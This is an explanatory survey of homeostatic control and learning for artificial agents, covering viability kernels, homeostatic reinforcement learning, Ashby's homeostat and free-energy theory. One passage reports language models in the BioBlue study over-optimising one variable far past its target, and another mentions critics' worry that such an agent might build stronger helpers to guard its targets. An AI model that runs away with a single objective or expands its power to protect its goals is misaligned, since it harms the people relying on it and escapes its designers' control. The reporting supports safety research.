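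Control barrier functions avoid computing the whole kernel. The designer chooses a function that is positive throughout some safe region, and the controller rejects any action that would make it fall too fast. For the robot, the function could be its spare charge, which may fall by no more than half in one step. At distance 5 with 15 units of charge, the robot has 5 to spare. Moving away would leave it with 1 to spare, so the controller refuses, although the robot would still be inside the kernel. At that distance, it needs at least 18 units to move further out. Each check takes a single calculation, but the designer must first find a suitable function, which is much harder for a walking robot than for one in a corridor.

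The number of points in a grid rises steeply with the number of variables. At 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. For systems with linear equations, researchers have found faster methods that replace the grid with simpler shapes such as ellipsoids. *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* (2014) describes several of these methods as efficient and scalable, though it reports that one quickly loses accuracy over longer periods. Another approach trains a machine-learning model on the grid points to estimate the kernel's boundary. If an agent sees through a camera, every pixel could count as a variable, which would make the grid too large to fill in, so a designer would have to choose a few quantities to track.

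The kernel is also only as accurate as the designer's description of the motions. If the robot's motors wear until each move uses 3 units of charge, but the robot still follows the old rule, it will leave cell 5 with 11 units and run out just after cell 2.

### Noise, repair and the need for a threshold

If the designer knows the worst case, the theory can allow for it. Suppose each move uses either 2 or 3 units, and the robot can't tell which in advance. It should then plan for 3. The kernel shrinks to the states with c greater than 3d, so at distance 5 the robot needs at least 16 units. Aubin and colleagues call this worst-case treatment "tychastic" and contrast it with the stochastic approach, which works with averages.

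In a single-author preprint dated January 2026, Tsiokos applies a worst-case rule to the agent on the ring. The agent can move left or right, or spend part of its budget, which is topped up regularly, on a repair. Noise sometimes damages it. In the main test, a state counted as safe if the agent was undamaged and had at least 1 unit in its budget, and an action was acceptable only if every possible next state was in the kernel. Across 64 combinations of noise and repair cost, with the probability of damage running from 0 to 0.7 and the cost from 0 to 7, the kernel ranged from 56 states to none.

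Tsiokos describes this as a collapse that occurs as noise increases, unless repair uses little enough of the agent's budget to be routine. The budget's effect is plausible, since an agent can't rely on a repair that its budget doesn't cover. But the effect of noise can't be gradual under this definition. A 10% chance of damage rules out the same actions as a 70% chance, so the size of the kernel can change only between no noise and some noise. In a second test, which ignored damage and checked only the budget, the kernel had 64 states at both ordinary and high noise. It had none when the agent had no repair action, so the budget must have been the cause.

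In the main test, a kernel could exist despite the noise only because repair always worked. But if every ordinary move carries some risk of damage, the agent can stay in such a kernel, where it is safe forever, only by repairing itself at every step and doing nothing else.

Often there is no worst case to plan for. If errors follow a bell curve, they have no maximum size, so there is always some chance of one large enough to push the system over a limit. Suppose the robot's battery has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing at each step, whatever its charge or location. Then no state is safe forever, and the kernel is empty. McShaffrey and Beer likewise note that their cells would all die eventually under continuing noise. States can still be compared by expected lifespan. Early work suggests that mild noise blurs the sharp boundary between survival and death into a band across which expected lifespan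 changes steeply.

To get a usable set back, a designer has to choose a time period and an acceptable probability of lasting that long. The robot with the unreliable battery has at best a 90.5% chance of lasting 100 steps, so all 2,550 states of the original kernel qualify if the designer requires a 90% chance, but none do at 95%. The right threshold depends on what the robot is for and how much it would cost to replace, which the theory doesn't cover. An agent that maximised its chance of staying in range wouldn't need a threshold, but it would always have a reason to keep reducing any remaining risk.

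## Rewarding an agent for returning to a set point

A set point gives the charging robot a reason to prefer one safe charge level to another, which the viability kernel didn't. But a set point of 70 doesn't specify where the charger is or when the robot should set off for it.

Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory, which dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, held that animals learn to repeat whatever relieves a bodily need. It couldn't explain why animals also work for things that relieve no need themselves, such as money or a light that comes on before food. Reinforcement learning can explain that, but takes the rewards as given. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combined the two by defining reward as the relief of need and having an ordinary learning algorithm learn from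 it. They intended this as a theory of animal brains, and other researchers have since used it to build artificial agents.

### Reward as a fall in drive

The internal state H lists the agent's essential variables, h1 to hN. The set point H* lists their target values. Keramati and Gutkin define the drive as

D(H) = (|h1* − h1|^n + … + |hN* − hN|^n)^(1/m)

where n and m are numbers that the theorist chooses. If an event changes the internal state by K, its reward is

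r = D(H) − D(H + K)

With n = 2, m = 1 and a single variable, the drive is the squared distance from the set point. For the robot, with a set point of 70, each step at the charger then earns:

| Charge before | Charge after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 900 | 400 | 500 |
| 50 | 60 | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| 60 | 70 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 70 | 80 | 0 | 100 | −100 |

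If drive were plain distance, the first three steps would earn 10 each. Squaring the distance means that the same ten units earn a robot more when it is further from its set point. Similarly, hungrier rats will press a lever more times for a piece of food before they give up.

Squaring also makes the robot cautious. Suppose its charge is 40 and it can choose between a charger that always adds 15 units and one that adds either 30 or nothing, with equal odds. The reliable charger earns 900 − 225 = 675. The other earns 900 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 450. The robot therefore prefers the reliable charger, even though both add 15 units on average.

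The choice of n and m matters more when there are several needs. If the drive is a sum of squares, thirst has no effect on how rewarding food is. In animals, thirst often does have an effect, and Keramati and Gutkin reproduce this by setting n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, a meal that cuts a food deficit from 2 to 1 earns a reward of 3 if the animal isn't thirsty, but only about 0.8 if it also has a water deficit of 3.

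### What the agent ends up minimising

A reinforcement learning agent maximises the discounted total of its rewards, which isn't obviously the same as staying near a set point. Keramati and Gutkin's main result is that the two coincide. Write D0 for the drive at the start, D1 for the drive one step later, and so on, and g for the discount factor. The total is

(D0 − D1) + g(D1 − D2) + g²(D2 − D3) + …

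Every drive after the first appears twice. D1 appears once with a minus sign and once multiplied by g, so together the two come to −(1 − g)D1. The two appearances of D2 come to −(1 − g)gD2. Collecting the terms gives

total = D0 − (1 − g)(D1 + gD2 + g²D3 + …)

The agent cannot change D0, so if g is below 1, it gets the highest total by minimizing the discounted sum of later drives. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the set point. It also holds for a run that never ends, as long as the drive has an upper limit.

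To check the formula, suppose the robot starts at a charge of 40 with g = 0.9. If it charges straight away, it receives rewards of 500, 300 and 100, for a discounted total of 500 + 270 + 81 = 851. The later drives are 400, 100 and 0, so the formula also gives 900 − 0.1 × (400 + 90) = 851. If the robot first runs a one-step errand that uses 10 units of charge, it loses 700, regains the 700 with its first step of charging, and then receives the same three rewards two steps later than before. The discounted total falls to about 619.

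When g is 1, all the drives between the first and the last cancel. Both routes earn exactly 900, because both begin at 40 and finish at 70. The robot could let its charge fall to 1 on the way without losing any reward. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that an animal must discount future rewards to remain stable, and they suggest this as a reason animals do.

That conclusion depends on rewarding changes in drive. A designer could instead penalize the agent at every step by its current drive. The penalties would then total 400 + 100 = 500 on the direct route and 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000 on the errand route, so the robot would prefer the direct route even without discounting.

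Rewarding changes does make learning easier, because the agent finds out at once whether a step helped. The reward for a step from drive D to a new drive D′ can be split into two parts:

D − D′ = (D − gD′) − (1 − g)D′

Over a whole run, the discounted sum of the first part is D0 whatever the agent does, so this part guides learning without changing which behaviour is best, a technique known as reward shaping. Yoshida and colleagues mention this connection in their review of the field. The second part is a small penalty for the new drive. Yoshida et al. (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, compared the homeostatic rewards used in earlier studies and found that the difference in drive performed best.

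The two kinds of reward also lead to different behaviour when the robot can die. Suppose a faulty charger can only hold the robot at 40, and the robot can either stay there for ever or run itself flat in one step. If the robot is penalised by its drive at every step, staying brings a penalty of 900 each time, which comes to 9,000 with a discount factor of 0.9. Running flat brings a single penalty of 4,900 because the run then ends, so the robot runs itself flat. If its reward is the fall in drive, staying earns 0 and running flat earns 900 − 4,900 = −4,000, so it stays. Rewarding the fall in drive has the same effect as continuing to penalise the dead robot for its fatal deviation for ever. A designer who penalises the drive itself has to add a penalty for death.

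### Acting early, and being misled

An agent that minimises future drive can act before anything has gone wrong, unlike a thermostat, which reacts to the temperature it measures. Keramati and Gutkin illustrate this with an older experiment on rats. Each day the experimenters gave a signal and then injected alcohol, which lowers body temperature. On the first day the rats' temperature dropped sharply, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves up in advance.

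A simulated agent that chose between warming itself and doing nothing learned the same response, because a small deviation before the injection prevented a larger one afterwards. The robot can do something similar. Suppose it predicts that a power cut will soon drain 40 units of its charge. If it waits at 70, it will drop to 30, with a drive of 1,600. If it charges to 90 first, its drive will be 400 before the cut and 400 after it, so it does better by leaving the set point early.

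All of this assumes that the agent correctly measures how an event affects it. Animals find a meal rewarding before it reaches the bloodstream, so Keramati and Gutkin suppose that the brain uses taste to estimate the benefit. This fits an experiment that David McFarland published in 1969. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water into their mouths but not one that delivered it straight into their stomachs, even though the water in the stomach quenched their thirst. Relying on an estimate means that the reward can also be wrong. Animals seek saccharin, for example, which tastes nourishing but contains no calories. Keramati and Gutkin note that their main result holds only if the estimate is unbiased.

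A fixed bonus can also mislead the agent. One model of very palatable food adds a constant T to the reward for eating it. With squared distance, the agent then defends a level T/(2K) above its real set point, where K is the size of a helping. Suppose a robot's set point is 70 and its designer adds 200 points to every step of charging. The step from 70 to 80 then earns −100 + 200 = 100, and the step from 80 to 90 earns −300 + 200 = −100, so the robot charges to 80. A designer who adds a bonus to speed up learning could shift the level the agent defends without noticing.

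An agent that learns which states are bad by visiting them may die before it has learned enough to avoid them. Keramati and Gutkin argue that this needn't happen. They simulated an agent that could raise or lower one variable by 1 unit at each move, and started it 30 units from its set point with no knowledge of which moves were good. A long series of wrong moves is unlikely, and the punishment for each wrong move makes the agent less likely to repeat it. One agent made a million moves and never went more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 agents that made 1,500 moves each, the largest deviation was 61 units.

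Whether that is safe depends on where the fatal limit lies. A limit at 50 would have killed at least one of those agents. Their internal state also changed only when they changed it, whereas the robot uses charge while it explores and could run out before finding the charger.

### Bodies that run down

Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, objected that the original theory lets an agent reach its set point once and then stay there by doing nothing. They gave the agent a body that changes all the time, whether or not it acts, and replaced separate steps with continuous time. The reward at any moment is the rate at which the drive is falling. The main result survives in almost the same form:

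total = D(now) + ln(g) × J

J is the continuous discounted sum of all future drive. The logarithm of g is negative when g is below 1, so the agent again gets the most reward by keeping J small. For g = 0.9, ln(g) is about −0.105, close to the −0.1 in the version with steps.

The idea was tested in a simulated enclosure with resources at fixed places. The agent could walk, run, turn, eat and sleep. Moving tired its muscles until it had to rest, and staying awake too long eventually forced it to sleep. It knew its drive function but had to learn how its body and surroundings worked. One neural network predicted what each action would do, and another estimated J. The agent usually took the best action according to the two networks, and sometimes a random one. After training, its estimates of J were lower near whichever resource it lacked, which suggests that it had learned where to go for each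 need. The evidence is a set of maps of these estimates from a single environment.

A follow-up paper, *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024), tracked the internal variables themselves. The agent needed two resources, with set points of 1 and 2, and began with very little of either. Both levels fell below zero early in training, but by about 8,000 steps they were approaching their set points, and by 14,000 the agent's behaviour had settled. The simulation let the agent continue with negative levels, so the result shows that such an agent can learn to regulate itself, but not that it would survive long enough to do so.

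### Learning to walk in order to eat

An agent with a more complicated body has to learn to move before it can regulate anything. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged animal with eight joints. Every twentieth of a second, a neural network set the force at each joint. The network's inputs were the animal's posture, the distance and direction of nearby food, and the levels of two imaginary nutrients, red and blue. Each nutrient had a set point of 0, and the animal died if either level went above 1 or below −1. Each run lasted at most 60,000 steps, or fifty minutes of simulated time.

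The reward was 100 times the fall in squared distance from the set point, minus small penalties for poor posture and effort. The animal got no reward for walking or for reaching food. Yoshida had earlier rewarded an agent for each piece of food it captured, but according to Laurencon and colleagues, that didn't produce homeostasis.

The 2024 study asked whether such an agent would balance its diet as real animals do. Biologists test this by giving an animal only unbalanced food. Suppose an animal needs 100 units each of red and blue, and its food contains three parts red to one part blue. It can't reach both targets, so it has to eat too much red, too little blue, or both. Biologists have described three typical compromises:

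| Compromise | Red eaten | Blue eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Closest distance: get as near as possible to both targets | 120 | 40 |
| Equal distance: exceed one target by as much as it misses the other | 150 | 50 |
| No interaction: meet one target and ignore the other nutrient | 300 | 100 |

Yoshida and colleagues obtained all three patterns with the same reward by changing the animal's metabolism. In the first version, both nutrients fell at a steady rate. In the second, the body used a surplus of one nutrient to make up for a shortage of the other. In the third, it discarded one nutrient as soon as the animal ate it. Changing how much each nutrient counted in the drive also shifted the animal's long-term diet.

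Two of these patterns are to be expected. An agent that minimises squared distance should come as close as it can to both targets, and one whose body discards red food has no reason to limit its intake. The study's contribution is to show the patterns in an agent that controlled its own joints and had to learn to walk. The patterns also show that a set point doesn't determine behaviour by itself. Two agents with identical rewards can eat very different diets because their bodies process food differently, so predicting what a homeostatic agent will do requires a good model of its body.

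Dulberg and colleagues gave each of the agent's needs a separate learner and let the learners compete to choose the next action. Yoshida and colleagues report in a review that this improved efficiency in complex environments, and they also describe homeostatic learning on a real robot. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States* (2024) explores tying one agent's welfare to another's.

### Several needs at once

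Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher in Estonia, recommends homeostasis as a way to make AI systems safer. In his version an agent has many objectives, each with its own target, and the score for a state is minus the weighted sum of the squared deviations:

score = −[w1(h1 − h1*)² + … + wN(hN − hN*)²]

The weights w1 to wN determine how much each objective matters. Suppose the robot has a target charge of 70 with a weight of 1, and a target motor temperature of 40 degrees with a weight of 4. Each step of charging adds 10 units and heats the motors by 2 degrees. At a charge of 50 and a temperature of 45, the score is −(400 + 100) = −500. One step of charging raises it to −(100 + 196) = −296. A second would lower it to −(0 + 324) = −324, so the robot stops at a charge of 60 and lets its motors cool. With plain distances instead of squares, it would keep charging to 70, because each step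 would add 10 to the score for charge and subtract only 8 for heat. With squares, each further unit away from a target lowers the score by more than the last, so it takes a larger gain in another variable to make up for it.

The score is the negative of a drive, so the earlier derivation applies. With discounting, rewarding the agent with its score at every step favours the same behaviour as rewarding it for improvements in the score, provided the designer keeps counting the deviation after the agent dies.

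In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) argue that a homeostatic agent has a reason to stop because going too far damages the objective it is pursuing, whereas an ordinary maximiser that goes too far harms things its objective leaves out. They also argue that bounded needs rule out the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gets so much benefit from every resource that a society maximising total utility would have to give it everything. An agent that has to balance several concave objectives also has less reason to push one measure until it stops tracking what the designer wanted. Pihlakas and Kuriakose reserve set points for needs that are naturally limited and recommend diminishing returns for things that are useful without limit, such as money.

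Even with a ceiling on its score, the agent still has an incentive to make future deviations less likely, and critics object that it might build stronger helpers to guard its targets. Someone also has to choose the targets and weights.

A robot with only these objectives would have no reason to deliver parcels. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, combines internal regulation with an ordinary task. Each internal variable has a preferred range, the agent pays a cost when a variable leaves it, and the designer subtracts that cost from the task reward:

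reward = task reward − λ × internal cost

λ sets the weight of the internal penalty. Using a range gives the robot some of the freedom it had inside the viability kernel. Candia-Rivera suggests that the penalty may prevent success at the task from making up for serious internal damage, but subtracting it from the task reward can't guarantee this. Suppose the preferred range is 30 to 90, the penalty is the squared distance outside it, and λ is 1. A step at a charge of 20 then loses 100, and delivering a parcel worth 150 outweighs that. A larger λ increases the loss, but a valuable enough parcel will always outweigh it. A designer who wants an absolute limit needs something like the kernel's list of permitted actions.

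### Language models with two variables to regulate

The agents described so far learned from homeostatic rewards during training. *BioBlue*, which Pihlakas and Kuriakose revised in February 2026, tests whether language models can follow a homeostatic objective when they only read about it. The study ran two small models from 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, ten times each on every task, for 100 steps per run.

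In the simplest task, each of the two models had to regulate one internal level by choosing how much to eat at each step. Random changes also moved the level, lowering it slightly on average. The model earned 1 point for each unit it ate. Once the level was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of deviation. Before each choice, it saw its current level, its latest rewards and the history of the run so far. Both models mostly kept the level near its target, and failures were rare.

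The next task had two such levels, each with a target of 100. They didn't affect each other, so a model could have applied the same method to both. In some runs, though, the models drove one level far above its target while keeping the other close. In one run, GPT-4o mini did well for about 40 steps, then kept feeding the second level until it was 227 units too high. In the most extreme run, the same model began to overfeed the second level at step 8. From step 31 its servings grew from 15 units, mostly by 5 at a time, and reached 325 by step 99. The level finished 10,978 units above its target.

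The one-point reward for each unit eaten can't explain this. Like the bonus for palatable food, it gives the model a reason to stay near the top of the acceptable range. But at step 99 the model earned 325 points for eating and lost almost 110,000 for the deviation. The model saw each level's rewards listed separately in the text it received, so it had the information it needed to stop.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to a runaway optimiser. One of their hypotheses is that the models fall back on maximising a single quantity, and another is that the models copy their own recent actions and lose track of the task. The numbers in the extreme run fit the copying hypothesis better. The task set no limit on how much a model could eat, so a model maximising consumption could have asked for a million units straight away. Servings that grow by 5 look more like the continuation of a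 number sequence. Running the task without the history would help to separate the two explanations, because the models couldn't see their earlier actions to copy them.

A different task gave the models 10 units per step to divide between two goals, each with diminishing returns and no target. Balancing the goals gave the highest reward, as it did for the warehouse robot with square roots in its utility function. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with a split of 3 and 7, drifted to 10 and 0 by step 11, and stayed there to the end, finishing with totals of 1,076 and 154. Telling the models that balance was beneficial improved their performance, but some runs still failed. Both models went to an extreme even though they received the right concave rewards. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that developers train language models on linear sums of objectives, and suggest that training them on concave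 ones would help, though they haven't tested this.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose did not report overall failure rates. They looked through the logs by hand for recurring patterns and published examples of each, along with the raw data. Ten runs per model would give only a rough estimate of how often the models failed. Far more capable models have since replaced the two they used, and these results can't show whether the newer models would fail in the same way. The results also aren't evidence against Keramati and Gutkin's method, because neither model had been trained on a reward for reducing drive.

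## Following a gradient: self-stabilising machines and free energy

An agent that learns from a homeostatic reward has to discover by trial and error which actions lower its drive. A machine doesn't need to learn this if its designer arranges for its ordinary motion to reduce some quantity, as a ball in a bowl rolls to the bottom. W. Ross Ashby's homeostat, built in the 1940s, could also find a stable arrangement by itself. The neuroscientist Karl Friston has since proposed that animals perceive, act, learn and evolve by reducing a single quantity, which he calls free energy.

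### Motion down a slope

A gradient flow is motion that always goes straight down the slope of some fixed function of the state. If V is the function and x is the state, the rule is

rate of change of x = −(gradient of V at x)

The gradient lists how steeply V rises as each variable increases, and the minus sign sends each variable the other way.

Suppose the charging robot is parked at its charger with a charge of 40 and a motor temperature of 50 degrees. The targets are 70 and 40, and the designer chooses

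V = ½(charge − 70)² + 2(temperature − 40)²

The two parts of the gradient are (charge − 70) and 4(temperature − 40). At the start they are −30 and 40, so the charge rises at 30 units an hour and the temperature falls at 40 degrees an hour. Both changes slow down as the variables approach their targets:

| Hours | Charge | Temperature | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 650 |
| 1 | 59.0 | 40.2 | 61 |
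| 2 | 65.9 | 40.0 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 68.5 | 40.0 | 1.1 |

A charger that supplies current in proportion to the missing charge and a fan that cools in proportion to the excess heat would produce this motion. Neither device predicts anything or compares plans.

V can never rise along the path. Its rate of change is the sum of each part of the gradient times the speed of the matching variable. In a gradient flow, each speed is minus its part of the gradient, so every product is minus a square. At the start, V falls at a rate of 30² + 40², or 2,500 an hour. It stops falling only where the slope is zero in every direction.

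A gradient flow therefore can't cycle. Returning to an earlier state would mean returning to the earlier, higher value of V, but V only falls as the system moves. Heartbeats, breathing and the state of a robot that alternates between delivering parcels and charging all repeat, so none of them is a gradient flow. Some systems that do settle down aren't gradient flows either. If x changes at the rate −x − y and y at the rate x − y, the system spirals in towards zero, getting closer all the time. It isn't a gradient flow because, in a gradient flow with two variables, y must affect the rate of change of x exactly as x affects the rate of change of y, and here the two effects are −1 and 1.

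The lack of planning becomes a problem once the robot leaves the charger. At cell 5 with 40 units of charge, waiting uses less charge than a step towards the charger, so a robot that always takes the action that leaves V lowest one step later will wait until its battery is flat. The designer would need a function that accounts for the journey, such as the estimate of all future drive that homeostatic reinforcement learning agents learn in training. A gradient flow can also settle in a shallow dip when a much deeper one is nearby.

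### A machine that rewires itself

The parked robot settles at its targets because someone connected the charger and the fan correctly. If the fan slowed down as the motors got hotter, the same parts would overheat the robot. Ashby wanted a machine that could correct such a mistake by itself. He built the homeostat from four Royal Air Force bomb-control units and finished it in March 1948 at Barnwood House, an English psychiatric hospital. Each unit had a pivoting magnet on top, and the magnet's angle from its central position served as an essential variable.

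The angle of each magnet controlled the current that its unit sent to the other three, and the currents a unit received turned its own magnet. With some wirings, the magnets returned to the centre after a knock, but with others each movement reinforced the next and the magnets swung away. When a magnet went past its limit, a rotary switch in its unit moved to another of its 25 positions, which changed the strength and direction of the incoming currents. Ashby had assigned the values for these positions at random. If the new wiring also failed, the switch moved again a few seconds later. Once every magnet stayed within its limits, the switches stopped and the machine kept that wiring.

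Ashby called this arrangement ultrastability. In lecture slides, Di Paolo (2006) explains that it has two feedback loops because Ashby thought many organisms face two kinds of disturbance. Ordinary feedback handles frequent small disturbances, and the second loop handles occasional lasting changes by altering the system's parameters when a variable reaches a critical value. Di Paolo adds that the mechanism in real organisms has yet to be found.

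The website Strix Research, retelling Ashby's account, describes a demonstration with three units in a ring. Unit 1 pushed unit 2, unit 2 pushed unit 3, and unit 3 pushed unit 1 in the opposite direction. Pressing magnet 1 down therefore sent an upward push back to it, which kept the ring stable. Reversing the link from unit 2 to unit 3 by hand made the push come back downwards, so the magnets ran out of range. The switch between units 1 and 2 then tried one setting after another until it reversed the link from unit 1 to unit 2 as well, which made the ring stable again.

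Ashby chose the limits and the set of possible wirings, but he didn't have to know which wiring would work or what would go wrong. This is an advantage over a controller designed for one known environment. However, the machine has to fail before it can learn, because it changes its wiring only after a variable has left its range. The homeostat lost a few seconds when this happened, but an animal or a robot would need to start rewiring well before a variable reached a fatal limit, with enough time left to try several wirings that make matters worse.

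The search also gets much longer as the number of connected parts grows. The homeostat's four switches had 390,625 combinations. If a machine has twenty parts, half of each part's settings are good, and the whole is stable only when all twenty are good at once, a random search needs about a million tries on average. At three seconds a try, that takes 36 days. With forty parts, it takes about 100,000 years. But if each part can test its own setting separately and keep a good one, twenty parts need about six rounds on average and forty need about seven.

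Ashby's answer was a "multistable" system, made of ultrastable parts that affect one another only some of the time. Keeping the parts separate saves time and also protects what the machine has already learned. The homeostat lost its old wiring whenever it found new wiring, so it had to search again if the earlier conditions came back. In his notes on how adaptations accumulate (*Volume 20 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*), Ashby (1956) recorded a proof that the learning parts have to be separate, which he judged better than the one in his book.

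### Surprise and free energy

In Friston's theory, the quantity that an organism keeps low is related to surprise, a technical term for how improbable an observation is under the agent's model of the world:

surprise = −ln p(observation)

If the model assigns a probability of 90% to a normal battery reading and 10% to a low one, their surprises are 0.1 and 2.3. An agent with low average surprise mostly makes observations that are likely under its model. Friston claims that for a living thing these are the observations compatible with staying alive.

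To calculate surprise exactly, an agent has to add up the probabilities of all the hidden causes that might have produced the observation, and in a realistic world there are far too many. Friston (2010), in *Some free-energy puzzles resolved*, gives this as the reason for bringing in free energy, which an agent can calculate and which is never lower than surprise:

free energy = surprise + (distance of the agent's beliefs from the best beliefs given the evidence)

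Suppose the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that its battery is low, and then its gauge reads "low". The gauge gives that reading 90% of the time when the battery is low and 10% of the time when it is fine. The probability of the reading was therefore 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, and its surprise is 1.71. Given the reading, the chance that the battery is low is 50%. If the robot goes on believing 10%, its free energy is 2.08. Moving its belief to 50% lowers the free energy to 1.71, the lowest any belief can achieve for this reading. To get below that, the robot has to act so that the gauge shows something else. In many of Friston's models, perception and action both work by gradient descent, changing beliefs and movements in the direction that lowers free energy fastest.

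Active inference is the version of the theory that deals with choosing actions. It has no separate reward. The designer instead writes down what the agent should prefer to observe as though it were what the agent expects to observe. For the robot, this could be a prior (a probability assigned before any evidence arrives) in the shape of a bell curve over charge, centred on 70 with a standard deviation of 10. Apart from a constant, the surprise of a given charge is then

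(charge − 70)² / 200

This comes to 4.5 at a charge of 40 and 0.5 at a charge of 60. It equals the squared drive of homeostatic reinforcement learning, divided by 200.

When the agent compares plans, it uses expected free energy, which counts information as well as preferences:

expected free energy = expected surprise under the preferences − expected information gain

Suppose the robot has 40 units and someone has moved its charger to one end of the corridor or the other, with equal odds. A notice one cell away shows which. Waiting leaves the robot with 39 units and a surprise of 4.81, and walking to the notice leaves it with 38 units and a surprise of 5.12. If the robot looked one step ahead and considered only its preferences, it would wait. But reading the notice resolves a 50–50 uncertainty, which is worth ln 2, or 0.69. Subtracting this brings the total for walking down to 4.43, below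 the 4.81 for waiting, so the robot goes to read the notice.

This result depends on the width of the bell curve. With a standard deviation of 5, the figures are 19.22 for waiting and 20.48 − 0.69 = 19.79 for walking, so the robot waits. A designer who chooses how sharply the agent prefers its target is therefore also choosing how much charge it will use to gather information.

### The dark room

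If animals minimise surprise, they should find a dark, silent, empty room and stay there, since few places are more predictable, but they don't. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) present this puzzle in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Sun and Firestone started a new dispute in 2020 when they argued in *The Dark Room Problem* that the usual answers were inadequate.

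The philosopher Colin Klein observed that hunger in an empty room is itself easy to predict, since it gets steadily worse until the person dies. So pointing out that someone in the room would get hungry doesn't help.

Friston answers that surprise depends on the model, and that animals are born with models in which starving in the dark is improbable. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives aversions to dehydration and low blood sugar as examples of these inborn expectations. The expectations differ between species, and *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* suggests that a dark room might suit a bat.

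Friston's answer works for the robot if its preferences are fixed. With the bell curve centred on 70, the surprise of the robot's charge rises from 0 to 24.5 as its battery runs down in the dark, so it has a reason to leave. If the robot instead learned its probabilities from its own past readings, an almost flat battery would become unsurprising after a long spell in that state. Klein treats the probabilities as a forecast in the point about hunger, whereas Friston treats some of them as a preference.

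Sun and Firestone accept that an agent will leave dark rooms if it expects not to stay in them. They object that the same reasoning would explain any behaviour. People would dance because they predict that they won't stand still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare this to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky replied that "reinforcement" no longer explained anything when Skinner used it this way.

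Two groups of defenders responded. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, argue that the expectations aren't arbitrary. A body keeps predicting adequate glucose throughout a famine, and this "optimistic" prediction drives the search for food. Given a description of an organism's body, its surroundings and the conditions under which it can survive, its behaviour should follow from minimising long-term prediction error. On their account, a hunger striker's social expectations temporarily carry more confidence than the bodily ones. Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, rely on the information term instead. An agent that wants low surprise over a long period has to learn about the world, so it will leave the room even if that increases its surprise for a while. They concede that this may not explain in detail why people ride rollercoasters or read poetry.

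Sun and Firestone's answer, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, adds a drip and a thermostat to the room so that it meets every bodily need. Most people would still want to leave. To explain this, the defenders would have to add optimistic predictions about friends and walks in the hills. But a prediction counts as optimistic only if it matches what the person wants, so the explanation would again depend on desires, which the theory was supposed to replace. Sun and Firestone also ask how long the "long term" is, since a day, a lifetime and the history of a species would give different results.

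Their most practical objection concerns pessimistic predictions. Someone who expects to drink too much at a party may bring less cash or ask friends to keep watch. If predictions worked like goals, that person would drink more to make the prediction come true. Similarly, a robot that used one set of probabilities for both predictions and goals might learn that its battery often runs flat and then start to prefer a flat battery. Active inference programs commonly avoid this by storing preferences separately from forecasts, so someone has to write the preferences.

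The rest of the dispute matters less to an engineer than to a psychologist, because a robot doesn't need human interests such as poetry. Its owner might be happy for it to stay in a room that kept its battery charged.

### Learning which states are normal

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built agents that learn the probabilities for themselves. The name stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. During each run, the agent keeps a statistical summary of the states it has visited so far, and its reward for reaching a new state is the logarithm of the probability that this summary gives it:

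reward = ln p(new state, given the states so far)

For example, if one square of a game board has been empty nine times out of ten, finding it empty again gives a reward of −0.1 and finding it full gives −2.3. The agent does best by reaching states it can keep returning to. It also sees the summary, so it can learn to accept some surprise early in a run if that means less later.

In Tetris, blocks keep falling whatever the player does, and a neglected board fills up with ever-changing patterns. The agent received no points for clearing rows or staying alive, but it learned to play almost perfectly, without losing, and did as well as an agent trained to avoid losing. In two tasks based on the video game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects flew at it. Agents that sought novelty did badly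 on these tasks. In Tetris they built increasingly varied piles of blocks, and the novelty-seeking humanoid jumped off the cliff.

Berseth and colleagues deliberately chose environments that become disordered when the agent does nothing useful. They measured this by comparing the variety (entropy) of the states different agents visited. In Tetris, the surprise-minimising agent reduced the entropy by 11.9 compared with random play, while a novelty-seeking agent raised it by only 1.5. In the Atari game Berzerk, the first agent reduced it by only 2.9 and the second raised it by 17.2. For this reason, the researchers expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games.

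Even in suitable environments, the agent sometimes needed help exploring. In one task, it had to escape pursuers through doors that moved between runs. It didn't reach the safe room until the experimenters added a bonus for visiting new places. It then learned to search for the doors, although searching was more surprising at first than staying where it was. A novelty bonus also improved its walking on a moving treadmill.

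*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the dark-room problem in a simple maze where nothing moved. A surprise-minimising agent learned to stand still, while a surprise-maximising agent explored the maze and reached the goal. In a second environment, where butterflies flew about at random, the surprise-minimiser caught them because each one it removed made the scene less varied. The surprise-maximiser avoided them.

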